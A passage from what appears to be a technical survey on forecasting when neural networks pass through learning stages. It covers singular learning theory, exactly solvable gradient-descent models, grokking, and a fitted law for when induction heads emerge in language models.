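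Chen and colleagues suggest that two solutions may be too far apart, or separated by too much high-loss territory, for SGD to cross between them in a reasonable time. Their sampling program had the same difficulty, even though it is designed to visit regions in proportion to their probability. At 4,000 examples, most of its chains started near 5+ and rarely left, although the hexagon was far more probable.

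Under the hypothesis, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before, provided the lower-order terms don't change. In the toy model, going from a variant of the square to the pentagon reduced the loss by about 0.018 per unit, and going from the pentagon to 5+ reduced it by about 0.005. This constrains what can come next, but it is of little practical use unless the LLC of the next solution is known.

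The hypothesis also does not easily explain stages such as LM3, in which both loss and LLC fall. The new solution should then have been more probable at every sample size, so there is no critical sample size unless the lower-order terms create one.

### A general solution that gives way to memorization

Even without exact numbers, the theory loosely predicts that training should reach simple, inaccurate solutions before complex, accurate ones. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* tested this on a case where the simpler solution is the one that generalizes.

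The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 16 input-output pairs. Each sequence followed a hidden linear rule drawn from a fixed list of M rules. A model can predict the next output well in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the pairs in the sequence and works equally well for rules that aren't on the list. Or it can memorize the list and work out which rule fits best. Memorization gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but this advantage shrinks as the list grows, and storing a longer list requires a more complex solution.

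From the free energy formula, the researchers derived three expectations:

- With a short list, memorization is both simpler and more accurate, so training should go straight to it.
- With a list of intermediate length, memorization is more accurate but more complex. Training should approach ridge regression first and switch later, and the switch should come later for longer lists.
- With a long list, memorization is only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

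The transformers behaved this way. For lists of 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialized. For 362 rules or more, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Estimated LLCs also had the expected order. The LLC of the memorizing networks rose with M and overtook that of the ridge networks near the list length where the temporary ridge stage began to appear.

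Earlier studies had reported both the temporary ridge stage and the threshold in M, so the theory explains a known pattern more than it forecasts a new one. Only the LLC measurements could have contradicted the theory, and they supported it only partly. The LLC of the memorizing networks unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, and those networks may have memorized their lists incompletely. The theory also implies that memorization should always replace the ridge solution eventually, but above the threshold it never did. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to too little training, too small a network, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning.

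Grokking goes the other way, from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one. If both fit the training data perfectly, the two main terms of the formula favor the general solution at every sample size. The long delay before it appears must then come from the lower-order terms or from the way SGD searches.

### Opposing staircases in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by acting and receiving rewards, so there are no correct answers to compute an ordinary loss from. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's average reward and the most it could earn. They proved a version of the free energy formula for this case. The proof covers, for example, deterministic environments in which some setting of the weights gives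 a perfect agent. The critical number of recorded episodes, n, again satisfies n / log n = Δλ / ΔG, where ΔG is the drop in regret.

They then trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Many agents went through three phases:

1. They moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
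2. They headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if it lay on the way.
3. They went directly to the cheese.

Regret dropped sharply at each phase change while the estimated LLC rose, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". Across 25 agents, the LLC averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The spread was wide, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last phase, but the increase across phases is clear. They took these measurements at the settings where the largest share of runs showed both transitions, so the averages describe the cases that fit the pattern best.

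Some agents skipped the middle phase, and the free energy formula helps explain why. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the middle phase's solution becomes the most probable one only if the step from the first phase to the middle one reduces regret by more, per unit of added LLC, than the step from the middle phase to the last. The average LLC rose by 98 in the first step and by 203 in the second, so the middle phase should appear only if the first step reduces regret by at least about half as much as the second. When rewards lose little value with delay, a faster route to the corner is worth less, so the first step reduces regret by less. The agents skipped the middle phase when rewards lost 1% of their value per move and the cheese was in a random place in 60% or 70% of episodes. When rewards lost 2% per move and the cheese was in a random place in 70% of episodes, they skipped it only some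 of the time.

This kind of reasoning could forecast which stage comes next, but it requires a description of every candidate stage. Elliott and colleagues had to define the phases before they could detect them automatically by measuring how close an agent's behavior was to each one. In every run, the LLC fell gradually during the second half of the third phase, while behavior barely changed.

### How much data a copying head needs

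In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found a closer match between Bayesian theory and ordinary training. They studied a single attention layer that learns the first half of an induction circuit, copying the previous token. They calculated the posterior over attention patterns directly, without using the LLC, and reduced it to a competition between attending to every token equally and attending only to the previous one.

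The theory predicts that for softmax attention, the kind in standard transformers, the favored pattern changes abruptly at about 300 training sequences. For linear attention, a simplified version common in theoretical work, it predicts a continuous change at a small amount of data, followed by a gradual shift toward copying. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the abrupt change by sampling from the posterior and by training networks with Adam.

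This forecast is made before training, and it covers both what the network will learn and how abruptly that changes with the amount of data. But each data point is a separate network trained on a dataset of fixed size. A developer can use the theory to predict that 100 sequences are too few and 800 are enough, but not to predict the step at which a network trained on 800 sequences will start to copy. The researchers also assumed the two competing patterns from the start, based on symmetry. They excluded training runs that got stuck in poor solutions, which are the runs where gradient training differs from Bayesian theory.

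### Waiting times

Knowing which of two solutions is more probable isn't enough to predict how long the change from one to the other will take. At ordinary temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamonds don't turn into graphite on any human timescale because the atoms would first have to pass through arrangements with much higher energy. The Arrhenius law relates the rate of a chemical reaction to the height of its energy barrier.

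Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, looked for a similar law in neural networks. He proposed that the time between memorization and grokking depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. His experiment therefore tests a substitute for the Arrhenius law, which uses the barrier between the solutions. He acknowledges that nobody yet has a principled way to estimate that barrier.

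Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the waiting time fell as the free energy difference rose, but the fit was weak. He counts the negative slope as consistent with his hypothesis, although his formula would give a positive slope if its temperature setting is positive, as such settings normally are. He repeated the test on 60 runs of the toy model of superposition. The slope was positive there, but it became negative when he used a different method to detect transitions, and he called that experiment inconclusive.

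Even a strong result would not have been a forecast, because he calculated the free energy difference from networks that had already grokked. The fit left out the 332 runs that didn't grok, which a theory of waiting times should also account for.

### What the forecast requires

The critical sample size depends on the loss and LLC of both solutions, including the one the network hasn't reached. In the toy model, researchers can calculate these values algebraically, although Chen and colleagues found 18 families of solutions and don't claim to have found them all. For a transformer, researchers have to get the values from an earlier network that already learned the later solution. That may be acceptable for a repeat run, but they can't use the formula to forecast an ability that no network has yet shown, because they have no values to put into it.

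Sample size also differs from training time. Chen and colleagues' SGD runs used the same 1,000 examples for thousands of passes, so n stayed constant while the network went through several stages. When training keeps drawing fresh data, a natural choice for n is the amount of data seen so far. Elliott and colleagues suggest this for reinforcement learning, counting every episode up to the current step, but they use it only to derive qualitative predictions.

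A rough calculation shows how badly this substitution can fail. During LM4, the stage in which induction heads formed, the loss of Hoogland and colleagues' language model fell by 0.40 and its LLC rose by 8.62. The formula then gives a critical sample size of about 100 tokens, but the stage began after roughly 850 million. Even if the true increase in the LLC were a thousand times larger, the formula would give fewer than 300,000 tokens. The prior could delay the crossing further. Still, the most natural reading is that the data favored induction heads very early and SGD took a long time to find them.

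### From Bayesian learning to SGD

In its original, narrow sense, developmental interpretability is a method with three steps. Researchers first model SGD as Bayesian learning, which is harder to run but easier to describe mathematically. They then use singular learning theory to derive predictions and measuring tools for the Bayesian process. Finally, they apply these to real training runs. The first step is an assumption, and the third tests whether it is useful. So far the results support using the LLC as a measuring tool and the general order from simple to complex, but they don't support using a critical sample size to predict when a transition will happen in training.

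A sympathetic criticism of the agenda is that this first step leaves out the most important piece, an account of learning with limited computation. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so any real learner must do something else. A fuller theory would describe a procedure that computers can run, possibly a sampling method, and identify a geometric quantity that determines how long the procedure takes to settle, much as the LLC determines how much data a solution needs. That quantity would matter more for forecasting than the LLC. The theory also explains little about what distinguishes transformers from other models with degenerate solutions. The agenda may also overemphasize phase transitions, since the theory could help explain why networks generalize even if they don't learn in stages.

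Several lines of work try to connect Bayesian learning to SGD. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to SGD. It adds that the two are closer than they look, because Khan and Rue have derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. Their result is a reason to expect some resemblance, but it doesn't give a way to convert a number of examples into a number of training steps. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD over long runs as diffusion through a porous material, with the learning coefficient describing the pores. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, because a theory of diffusion describes how fast things move. The paper presents the model as a framework for studying transitions, and extending it to adaptive methods such as Adam remains future work.

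The most rigorous analysis is Larsson's *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), which studies gradient descent with added noise and a very small learning rate, starting from weights that already have zero loss. If the loss is *a*²*b*⁴, for example, every point where *a* or *b* is zero is a perfect solution, but the LLC is 1/2 along the line *a* = 0 and 1/4 along the line *b* = 0. The analysis suggests that weights on the first line drift along it until they reach the second, and then stay there. The pull toward the simpler solutions becomes stronger as the weights approach them.

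Larsson has not yet proved that the full process converges to this behavior. The noise in his process is equally strong in every direction, unlike SGD's. He also considers a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns what happens as the dataset grows. His result may help explain why the LLC sometimes falls while performance stays the same, as it did late in the gridworld runs. It doesn't cover moves between solutions with different losses, such as the change from pentagon to hexagon.

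## Theory of gradient descent: networks whose stages can be calculated

The free energy formula compares two solutions without following the path that training takes between them. Other theorists start from the update rule. They choose networks simple enough that they can solve the equations for how the weights change, then calculate from the data both what the network will learn next and when. These forecasts need no earlier training run, but so far they cover only very simple networks.

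### Linear networks with two layers of weights

The standard example is a linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. With two weight matrices, its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its training is more complicated than a single matrix's, because the slope of the loss with respect to one layer depends on the current weights of the other. If both layers start near zero, both slopes are near zero, and the network learns almost nothing at first.

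Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They divided the relation between inputs and outputs into modes using singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent patterns. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the training data. In data about living things, for example, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

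Let u be the strength of a mode in the network's own input-output map. It starts at a small value u₀ and grows toward s according to

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. While u is small, its growth is proportional to its size, so it grows exponentially from almost nothing. The growth slows as u approaches s, which makes the whole curve S-shaped. The mode reaches half its final height at

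t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

If u₀ is 0.001, a mode of strength 2 reaches half height at about 1.90τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. Anyone who has the data can calculate both times, and the patterns the network will acquire, before training.

The starting strength u₀ affects the wait much more than the rise, which takes about 2.2τ/s from 10% to 90% of full height for any small u₀. Even the wait for the mode of strength 1 only doubles, to 6.9τ, if u₀ falls from one thousandth to one millionth, so a forecaster doesn't need to know u₀ precisely.

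The formula requires strong assumptions. The inputs must be whitened, meaning that their features are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. The starting weights must be small and aligned, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to the others, and is equally strong in both weight matrices. The learning rate must be small enough to treat training as continuous motion, an idealization called gradient flow.

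Nobody aligns starting weights this way in practice, since it requires decomposing the data first. Saxe and colleagues therefore trained networks from small random weights, on 32 items whose 1,000 features came from a branching tree of categories. The formula still gave a reasonable approximation for a linear network and for one with a nonlinear function (tanh) in its hidden layer. The nonlinearity and competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. The researchers warned that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depended on the task.

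### From one saddle to the next

With very small starting weights, the loss curve becomes a staircase. Each flat step corresponds to a saddle, a point where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. At each saddle that training visits in a linear network, the network has learned the strongest few modes and none of the others.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) states this as a theorem. If the next mode starts with a size of order ρ, training stays near each saddle for a time of order ln(1/ρ), then moves to the next saddle in a time that doesn't grow as ρ shrinks. If the hidden layer is wide enough to hold it, a mode of strength σ arrives at time 1/(2σ) in units of ln(1/ρ), so the arrival time is again inversely proportional to the mode's strength.

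The theorem concerns smooth training, but real training uses random batches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) added noise whose size and direction depend on the current weights, and found that it doesn't fundamentally change the sequence of saddles. The random motion along a mode peaks before the network has completely learned that mode, so the noise contains information about progress. They derived this for aligned weights of matching size across layers, and their experiments confirmed it qualitatively without those conditions.

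Depth makes the timing harder to forecast. For a linear network with D weight matrices, Saxe and colleagues derived

τ · du/dt = D · u^(2 − 2/D) · (s − u)

With three matrices, a small mode grows more slowly than exponentially, and the wait is roughly τ/(s · u₀^(1/3)). Making u₀ a thousand times smaller makes the wait ten times as long, whereas it only doubled the wait in the two-matrix network. A forecaster therefore needs to know the starting weights much better.

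The effect of depth on learning time also depends on how the starting weights are drawn. The theory predicted that, from suitable starting weights, learning time should stay nearly constant as networks get deeper. On images of handwritten digits, this held when the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, but learning time grew with depth when they were scaled random Gaussian weights.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

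In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of forecast to a wider class of two-layer networks, including some nonlinear ones. In their method, the network's output is the sum of contributions from hidden neurons, which all start with tiny weights. A neuron is dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably, and active afterward.

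The method works because dormant neurons barely change the output, and so barely change the error that the other neurons respond to. Theorists can therefore treat each dormant neuron as independent of the rest and follow its development separately. The next transition comes when one of them grows large enough to change the output noticeably.

The calculation repeats four steps:

1. Compute the residual, r(x) = y(x) − f(x), where y is the correct output and f is the combined output of the active neurons.
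2. For each dormant neuron i, compute its utility, U_i = E[f_i(x) · r(x)]. This is the average product of the neuron's output and the remaining error, so it is high when the neuron would help to correct that error. The neuron's weights turn toward directions of higher utility and, more slowly, grow at a rate that depends on that utility.
3. Add up each neuron's utility over time. The first neuron whose accumulated utility reaches its threshold becomes active, and this moment is the jump time.
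4. Let all the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. Then compute the new residual and begin again.

The jump-time condition for neuron i is

∫ κ U_i dt = c_i / η

where η is the learning rate and κ is the number of weights that multiply together in the neuron's output when it is small. A linear neuron has κ = 2, because its output is an input weight times an output weight. Its threshold c_i is the logarithm of 1 divided by its starting size. For κ = 3 the threshold is roughly 1 divided by the starting size, which is much larger and more sensitive to the start. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, a mode's highest possible utility is half its strength, and for small starting weights the condition gives essentially the same waiting time as their formula.

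The forecast covers what the network will learn as well as when, because the direction with the highest utility is the feature it will acquire. Kunin and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of network:

| Network | What it learns, in order | Forecast of timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear network, in which each regression coefficient is a product of two weights | Coefficients, as each reaches its threshold | Exact | Proved for vanishingly small starting weights |
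| Fully connected linear network | The strongest mode of the remaining error | Exact formula | Conjectured, with support from experiments |
| Attention without softmax, learning regression in context | Principal components of the inputs, largest first | Lower bound, or a numerical calculation | Agrees with an earlier analysis and with experiments |
| Network with squared activations, learning modular addition | Fourier frequencies, largest coefficient first | Lower bound, or a numerical calculation | Some steps proved, the whole sequence checked numerically |

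In tests on the diagonal network, measured loss curves approached the predicted staircase as the starting weights shrank. In the fully connected network, the conjectured formula predicted the growth of the modes well even when the inputs were correlated, a case that the simple S-curve formula doesn't cover. These tests all used small networks and the small starting weights that the theory requires. Kunin and colleagues have not proved that, for two-layer networks in general, their procedure approaches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink.

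Stages in this theory can remove structure as well as add it, because an active neuron can become dormant again. In the diagonal network, for example, a coefficient must return to zero before it can change sign.

### Which frequencies a network learns first

Modular addition is the most interesting of these cases because it involves the Fourier features that Nanda and colleagues had found in a trained transformer. Kunin and colleagues represent each number by shifting a fixed list of values, called the template, around a circle by that many places. A Fourier transform splits the template into waves of different frequencies, each with a coefficient that measures its size.

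They proved that a dormant neuron's initial utility is highest when its weights form a wave at the frequency with the largest coefficient. They also proved that there are no other local maxima, so nearly every neuron should turn toward that frequency. Once at least six neurons have that frequency, they can reproduce its part of the answer exactly. The utility for the remaining neurons then has the same form as before, but without the learned frequency, so the network next learns the frequency with the next-largest coefficient. To derive this, the researchers assumed, as a simplification, that a whole group of neurons becomes active at the same moment.

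A test of the prediction used addition modulo 20, with a template made of three waves whose coefficients were 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 hidden neurons learned the waves in that order. According to the theory, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. The lower bound on the wait before the network learns a wave varies with the inverse cube of the wave's coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the minimum wait eight times as long, other things being equal.

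This result doesn't determine which frequencies a network like Nanda and colleagues' will use. Such networks normally receive each number as a one-hot code, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A one-hot template contains every frequency with the same coefficient, so the data favor none of them and the outcome depends on the starting weights. A forecaster could still calculate the order from those weights, but not from the data alone.

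The theory also doesn't cover the surprising part of grokking, the long delay between memorization and generalization. Kunin and colleagues trained on every possible sum, so their networks had no held-out sums to generalize to. Their theory explains why networks learn features one after another. A separate group of models explains why the delay can occur.

### Grokking in models with exact solutions

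*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows grokking in a model with a single layer of weights and no nonlinearity. A "teacher" with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" of the same form learns from those labels. A prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold.

A finite training set covers some directions in input space better than others. The student corrects its errors quickly in the well-covered directions and slowly in the rest. The training loss gives little weight to poorly covered directions, but the test loss weights all directions equally, so the training loss falls below the threshold first.

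The delay depends mainly on r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For a very strict threshold and r below 1, it is approximately

Δt ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, the delay is about 720 steps when r is 0.5 and about 56,000 when r is 0.9. It becomes infinite as r approaches 1. Above that point the student never learns the rule completely, because no training example constrains some of the directions. The theory can therefore forecast that generalization won't come, which is where a method that only estimates dates would raise a false alarm.

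Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artifact of the threshold, because the test loss declines smoothly throughout and nothing happens inside the model when it passes the threshold. This is a good reason not to treat every late jump in accuracy as a change of mechanism. It doesn't rule out such a change in other networks, and Nanda and colleagues found one by examining the weights.

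*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) examines the role of weight decay in a different model, linear regression with more features than training examples. The examples determine only part of the weight vector, which gradient descent fits quickly. The rest starts at random values that spoil predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay removes these values, which takes a very long time when weight decay is weak.

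They proved, with high probability over the data and starting weights, an upper limit on when the training error becomes small and a lower limit on when the test error does. The lower limit on the test error time is inversely proportional to the weight decay. In their standard experiment, with 100 examples and 1,000 features, the limits imply that the model fits its training data by about step 1,500 and doesn't generalize before about step 12,000. When they varied the settings, the measured times changed as the limits predicted. The times depended on the settings in qualitatively the same way in a small nonlinear network that they trained to output zero.

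Their mechanism resembles the cleanup stage in Nanda and colleagues' networks. The theorem does not cover anything like the circuit formation that precedes cleanup, because a linear model does not form new mechanisms. Laws calibrated on actual training runs are needed to determine whether the theorem's dependence on weight decay also holds for transformers trained with AdamW.

### In-context learning and hierarchical features

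Researchers have since solved models of other abilities. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the exact training path of a single attention head without softmax as it learns in-context linear regression, with each training example following a different rule. For inputs with 10 dimensions and contexts of 100 examples, the theory predicts that a head trained on 10 rules memorizes them and its error on new rules rises during training, whereas with 100 rules that error falls steadily. Simulations agreed with both predictions.

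This model has no saddles, because Bai and Huang combined the head's query and key weights into one matrix and fixed its value weights. Its output then depends linearly on the weights, and each component of the error shrinks at its own constant rate. The attention model of Kunin and colleagues also performs in-context regression with linear attention, but it multiplies three sets of weights together, and its loss falls in steps. A forecaster therefore has to know how the architecture arranges its weights as well as which function it can compute.

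Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, addressed the harder problem of features that build on other features across several layers. They considered a limit in which the starting weights are tiny and the layers learn one after another. In this limit, each layer selects the directions in its input whose squares correlate most strongly with the correct answer. It then passes them through a nonlinear function to the next layer, which searches for new correlations among the results.

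A feature becomes learnable when its true correlation with the answer exceeds the chance correlations in a finite dataset. These chance correlations shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so the theory predicts how many examples each feature needs before it appears. In one constructed task with d input dimensions, the first layer of features should appear at about d^2.5 examples, while a method that can't learn intermediate features needs at least about d^4. For 100 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 examples compared with 100 million. In experiments on this task, the error fell near the predicted scale. In a test on photographs of animals and vehicles, features in different layers also appeared near their predicted thresholds.

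This is a forecast of what a deep network can learn from a given dataset, with some support from real data. But like the critical sample size in Bayesian theory, it predicts how many examples the network needs, not the training step at which it will learn.

### What fails in a transformer trained on text

A language model violates most of the assumptions behind these calculations, starting with depth. Kunin and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it covers only two-layer networks. Their argument requires each dormant neuron to have its own utility. In an induction circuit, neither the previous-token head nor the induction head has much utility for copying while the other is dormant, so nobody can rank them separately. Theorists are working on deeper networks, as in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), but no one has yet calculated the stages of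 a language model this way.

Starting weights are another obstacle, because practical networks don't begin close to zero. If u₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.001 in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the modes of strength 2 and 1 reach half height at 0.74τ and 1.10τ, and their rises take 1.1τ and 2.2τ. The two rises overlap almost completely, so the plateau between them disappears. The modes still follow the predicted order, but an observer would see no separate stages.

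Large starting weights or outputs can also change how a network learns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate one with three. When the learning network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three target neurons, which theorists call rich learning. When the output is multiplied by 30, the loss still falls but the weights hardly move, which is called lazy learning. A lazy network develops no new internal features whose appearance a theory could forecast.

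Each successful forecast starts from a known decomposition of the data: modes for a linear task, principal components for regression, and frequencies for modular addition. The most serious difficulty is that no one has a comparable list for text, with a strength for each item. The earliest stage, in which a language model learns bigram statistics, is a partial exception, because anyone can count bigrams before training. For later abilities, such as following an argument, no one knows what to count. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the main open problems in their field.

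Even a complete decomposition might not produce visible stages. If text contains many patterns of gradually decreasing strength, their S-curves could add up to a smooth loss curve. Kunin and colleagues note that loss curves in practice are often not visibly stepwise, and that smooth scaling laws may arise from many small transitions. A theory could then correctly predict when a network learns each pattern without identifying any point in training that stands out as the next stage.

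### Whether calculation is cheaper than training

To be useful for forecasting, a theory has to predict a training run with less computation than the run itself takes. Anyone with the starting weights, the data order and the settings could already, in principle, forecast the run perfectly by running it in advance.

For the simplest models, forecasting the stages takes little computation. The grokking formulas require only a few settings and properties of the data, and take seconds to evaluate. The formula of Saxe and colleagues requires one singular value decomposition. But in their whitened linear task, that decomposition also gives the weights that training would reach, so anyone who can make the forecast no longer needs to train the network.

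The computation required grows quickly for more complex models. Bai and Huang's exact solution requires the eigenvalues of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. Their toy model has 110 relevant weights. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has 3.4 million, so its matrix would have more than 11 trillion entries. The solution also would not apply to that model, because its output isn't linear in its weights. When Alternating Gradient Flows has no closed formula, researchers must simulate every dormant neuron and then fit the active ones, which amounts to a simplified form of training.

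A procedure from Dandi and colleagues may offer a compromise. It selects each layer's features in one pass, without the repeated updates of gradient descent. On the photographs, it did better than gradient descent when data were scarce and training was short. Because such a procedure needs less compute, it could show which features a dataset supports before a full training run, but it would not show when they would appear during training.

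Unlike a single simulation, a formula also shows how the delay changes with weight decay, learning rate or dataset size, so a developer can choose settings without trying each one.

### Whether a circuit's arrival is an aggregate

Simon and colleagues accept much of the objection that large networks have too many interacting parts for a theory of this kind ever to apply to them. They write that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can inspect every weight and know the update rule exactly. They also think a theory that tracks individual weights in practical systems is all but hopeless.

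Simon and colleagues reply that a useful theory doesn't need to track individual weights. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, because pressure is an average over so many of them that individual differences cancel. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to describe coarse aggregate statistics too, such as the loss or the overall curvature of the loss surface. They point to results that already work at this level. For example, a theory of how settings should scale with a network's width lets developers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one.

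They answer the complaint that decades of theory have produced little by saying that large networks are recent and that experiments on them cost less than those in other sciences. They also argue that partial theories can be useful long before anyone can fully explain a language model. These arguments are persuasive about the prospects for some theory, but they don't show that the theory will predict stages. They say no one can yet predict from first principles how fast the loss falls as models and datasets grow, a much coarser quantity than the date of a particular transition.

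Whether their program could forecast a named circuit, such as an induction head, depends on what someone wants to know about it. Which of the model's heads will do the copying is not an aggregate property, and it can depend on small differences in the starting weights.

The time at which a circuit arrives behaves more like a summary quantity. Copying appeared at similar times in all of Howe's transformers, and the induction stage came in the same place in every run by Hoogland and colleagues. Differences between individual heads partly cancel, perhaps because many heads could take the role and all of them are trained on the same data. In the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues, three quantities were enough to describe how the circuit forms. A theory of a few summary quantities could plausibly predict when a common circuit arrives, even if it can't predict where in the network.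 This is less likely for a rare circuit that forms only in some runs.

Someone would still have to choose the right quantities for such a theory. Muşat and colleagues could recognize the three that mattered because they knew what an induction head does. Simon and colleagues likewise describe induction heads as a phenomenon that interpretability researchers discovered and theorists then tried to explain. They expect their own theory to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself.

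## Laws fitted across runs: induction heads and grokking

Since a common circuit appears at similar times in similar networks, researchers can try to forecast when it will appear without a theory of how it forms. They record when it appears in many training runs, fit a formula to those times, and apply the formula to new runs. Two groups have fitted such formulas, one for when induction heads appear and one for the delay in grokking.

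### Dating the arrival of induction heads

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text each and saved 30 checkpoints per run. Most models had two layers and 50 million weights, and the largest had 350 million weights.

The study used the prefix-matching score to detect induction heads. The network reads a list of up to 50 random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token the first time. A head's score is the average share of its attention that goes to that token, and the network's score is the highest score among its heads.

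They then fit three connected straight lines to the curve of scores over training, one each for a flat stretch, a steep rise and a plateau. They define the emergence point as the first bend, where the flat stretch ends, so the law predicts the start of the rise, when the heads are still weak. Locating the bend requires most of the curve, so this method can score forecasts afterward but can't signal emergence during a run.

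### Batch size, context size and repetition

The batch size B is the number of sequences in each training step, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each sequence, so each step uses B × C tokens. Aoyama and colleagues varied B from 4 to 512 with C fixed at 1,024, and C from 4 to 2,048 with B fixed at 16.

With larger batches, induction heads emerged after fewer steps but more tokens, and they were weaker at the end of training. Longer contexts had the same effect on timing and also made the score climb more steeply. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed.

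Longer passages contain more repeated pairs of tokens, which might explain the steeper rise. To test this, the researchers kept B and C fixed and changed the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the rise steeper and the final heads stronger, but it had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. The correlation with the emergence point was −0.64, so with so few networks the test could have missed a real effect on timing. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads emerged.

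### The law

From these runs, Aoyama and colleagues derived a formula for the number of steps U before induction heads emerge:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Multiplying by the number of tokens per step gives the number of tokens N:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of training steps before induction heads form by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces the steps by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%. For a batch size (B) of 16 and a context size (C) of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens.

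Model size isn't in the formula because it had no detectable effect between 50 million and 6.9 billion weights. Within the margin of error, a hundredfold increase in size could still change the wait by a factor of up to about 1.8.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained networks with three random seeds at each of six settings. Converted from logarithms, the average emergence points compare with the formula as follows:

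| Batch size | Context size | Steps by the formula | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula's errors range from 2% to 37%. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically varied by much less, between 2% and 16%, so most of the larger errors come from the formula rather than from chance.

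### Fitted and held-out points

In the study, predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. This was calculated on the same 35 networks used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show that the formula can forecast new runs. The correlation also depends on measuring training in tokens rather than steps. The token count is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step, which the experimenter chooses and which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Because of that range, even a rule that every network needs the same number of steps would show a strong correlation in tokens.

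Cross-validation is a fairer test. In each of five splits, the researchers fitted the formula to 28 networks and predicted the steps for the other seven. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is good for a forecast made before training. But most of the held-out networks came from the same set of experiments, with the same tokenizer, data and learning rate, so this mainly shows that the formula works for similar networks.

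The language model of Hoogland and colleagues was not among the 35 and is a harder test of the formula. At the model's batch size of about 100,000 tokens per step, the formula predicts emergence before 300 million tokens for any context longer than 64 tokens, but the stage in which its induction heads formed began at about 850 million. How emergence is defined can't explain a gap this large, since the heads only began to attend to the right tokens in that stage. The formula has no term for the learning rate, the vocabulary or the type of network, any of which could matter. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, for instance, the wait in steps is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

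A longer context can make induction heads form later or sooner, depending on the task. In the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues, the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length, whereas here it shrinks. Aoyama and colleagues offer an explanation for a similar conflict with another study. A longer context provides more tokens per step and more repetition, which both speed up formation, but it also makes the right token harder to find. In ordinary text, the benefits seem to outweigh this difficulty, at least up to some context length. Some of their networks with very long contexts may have formed induction heads later, so the formula could fail for the long contexts that current models use.

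### The date in Pythia

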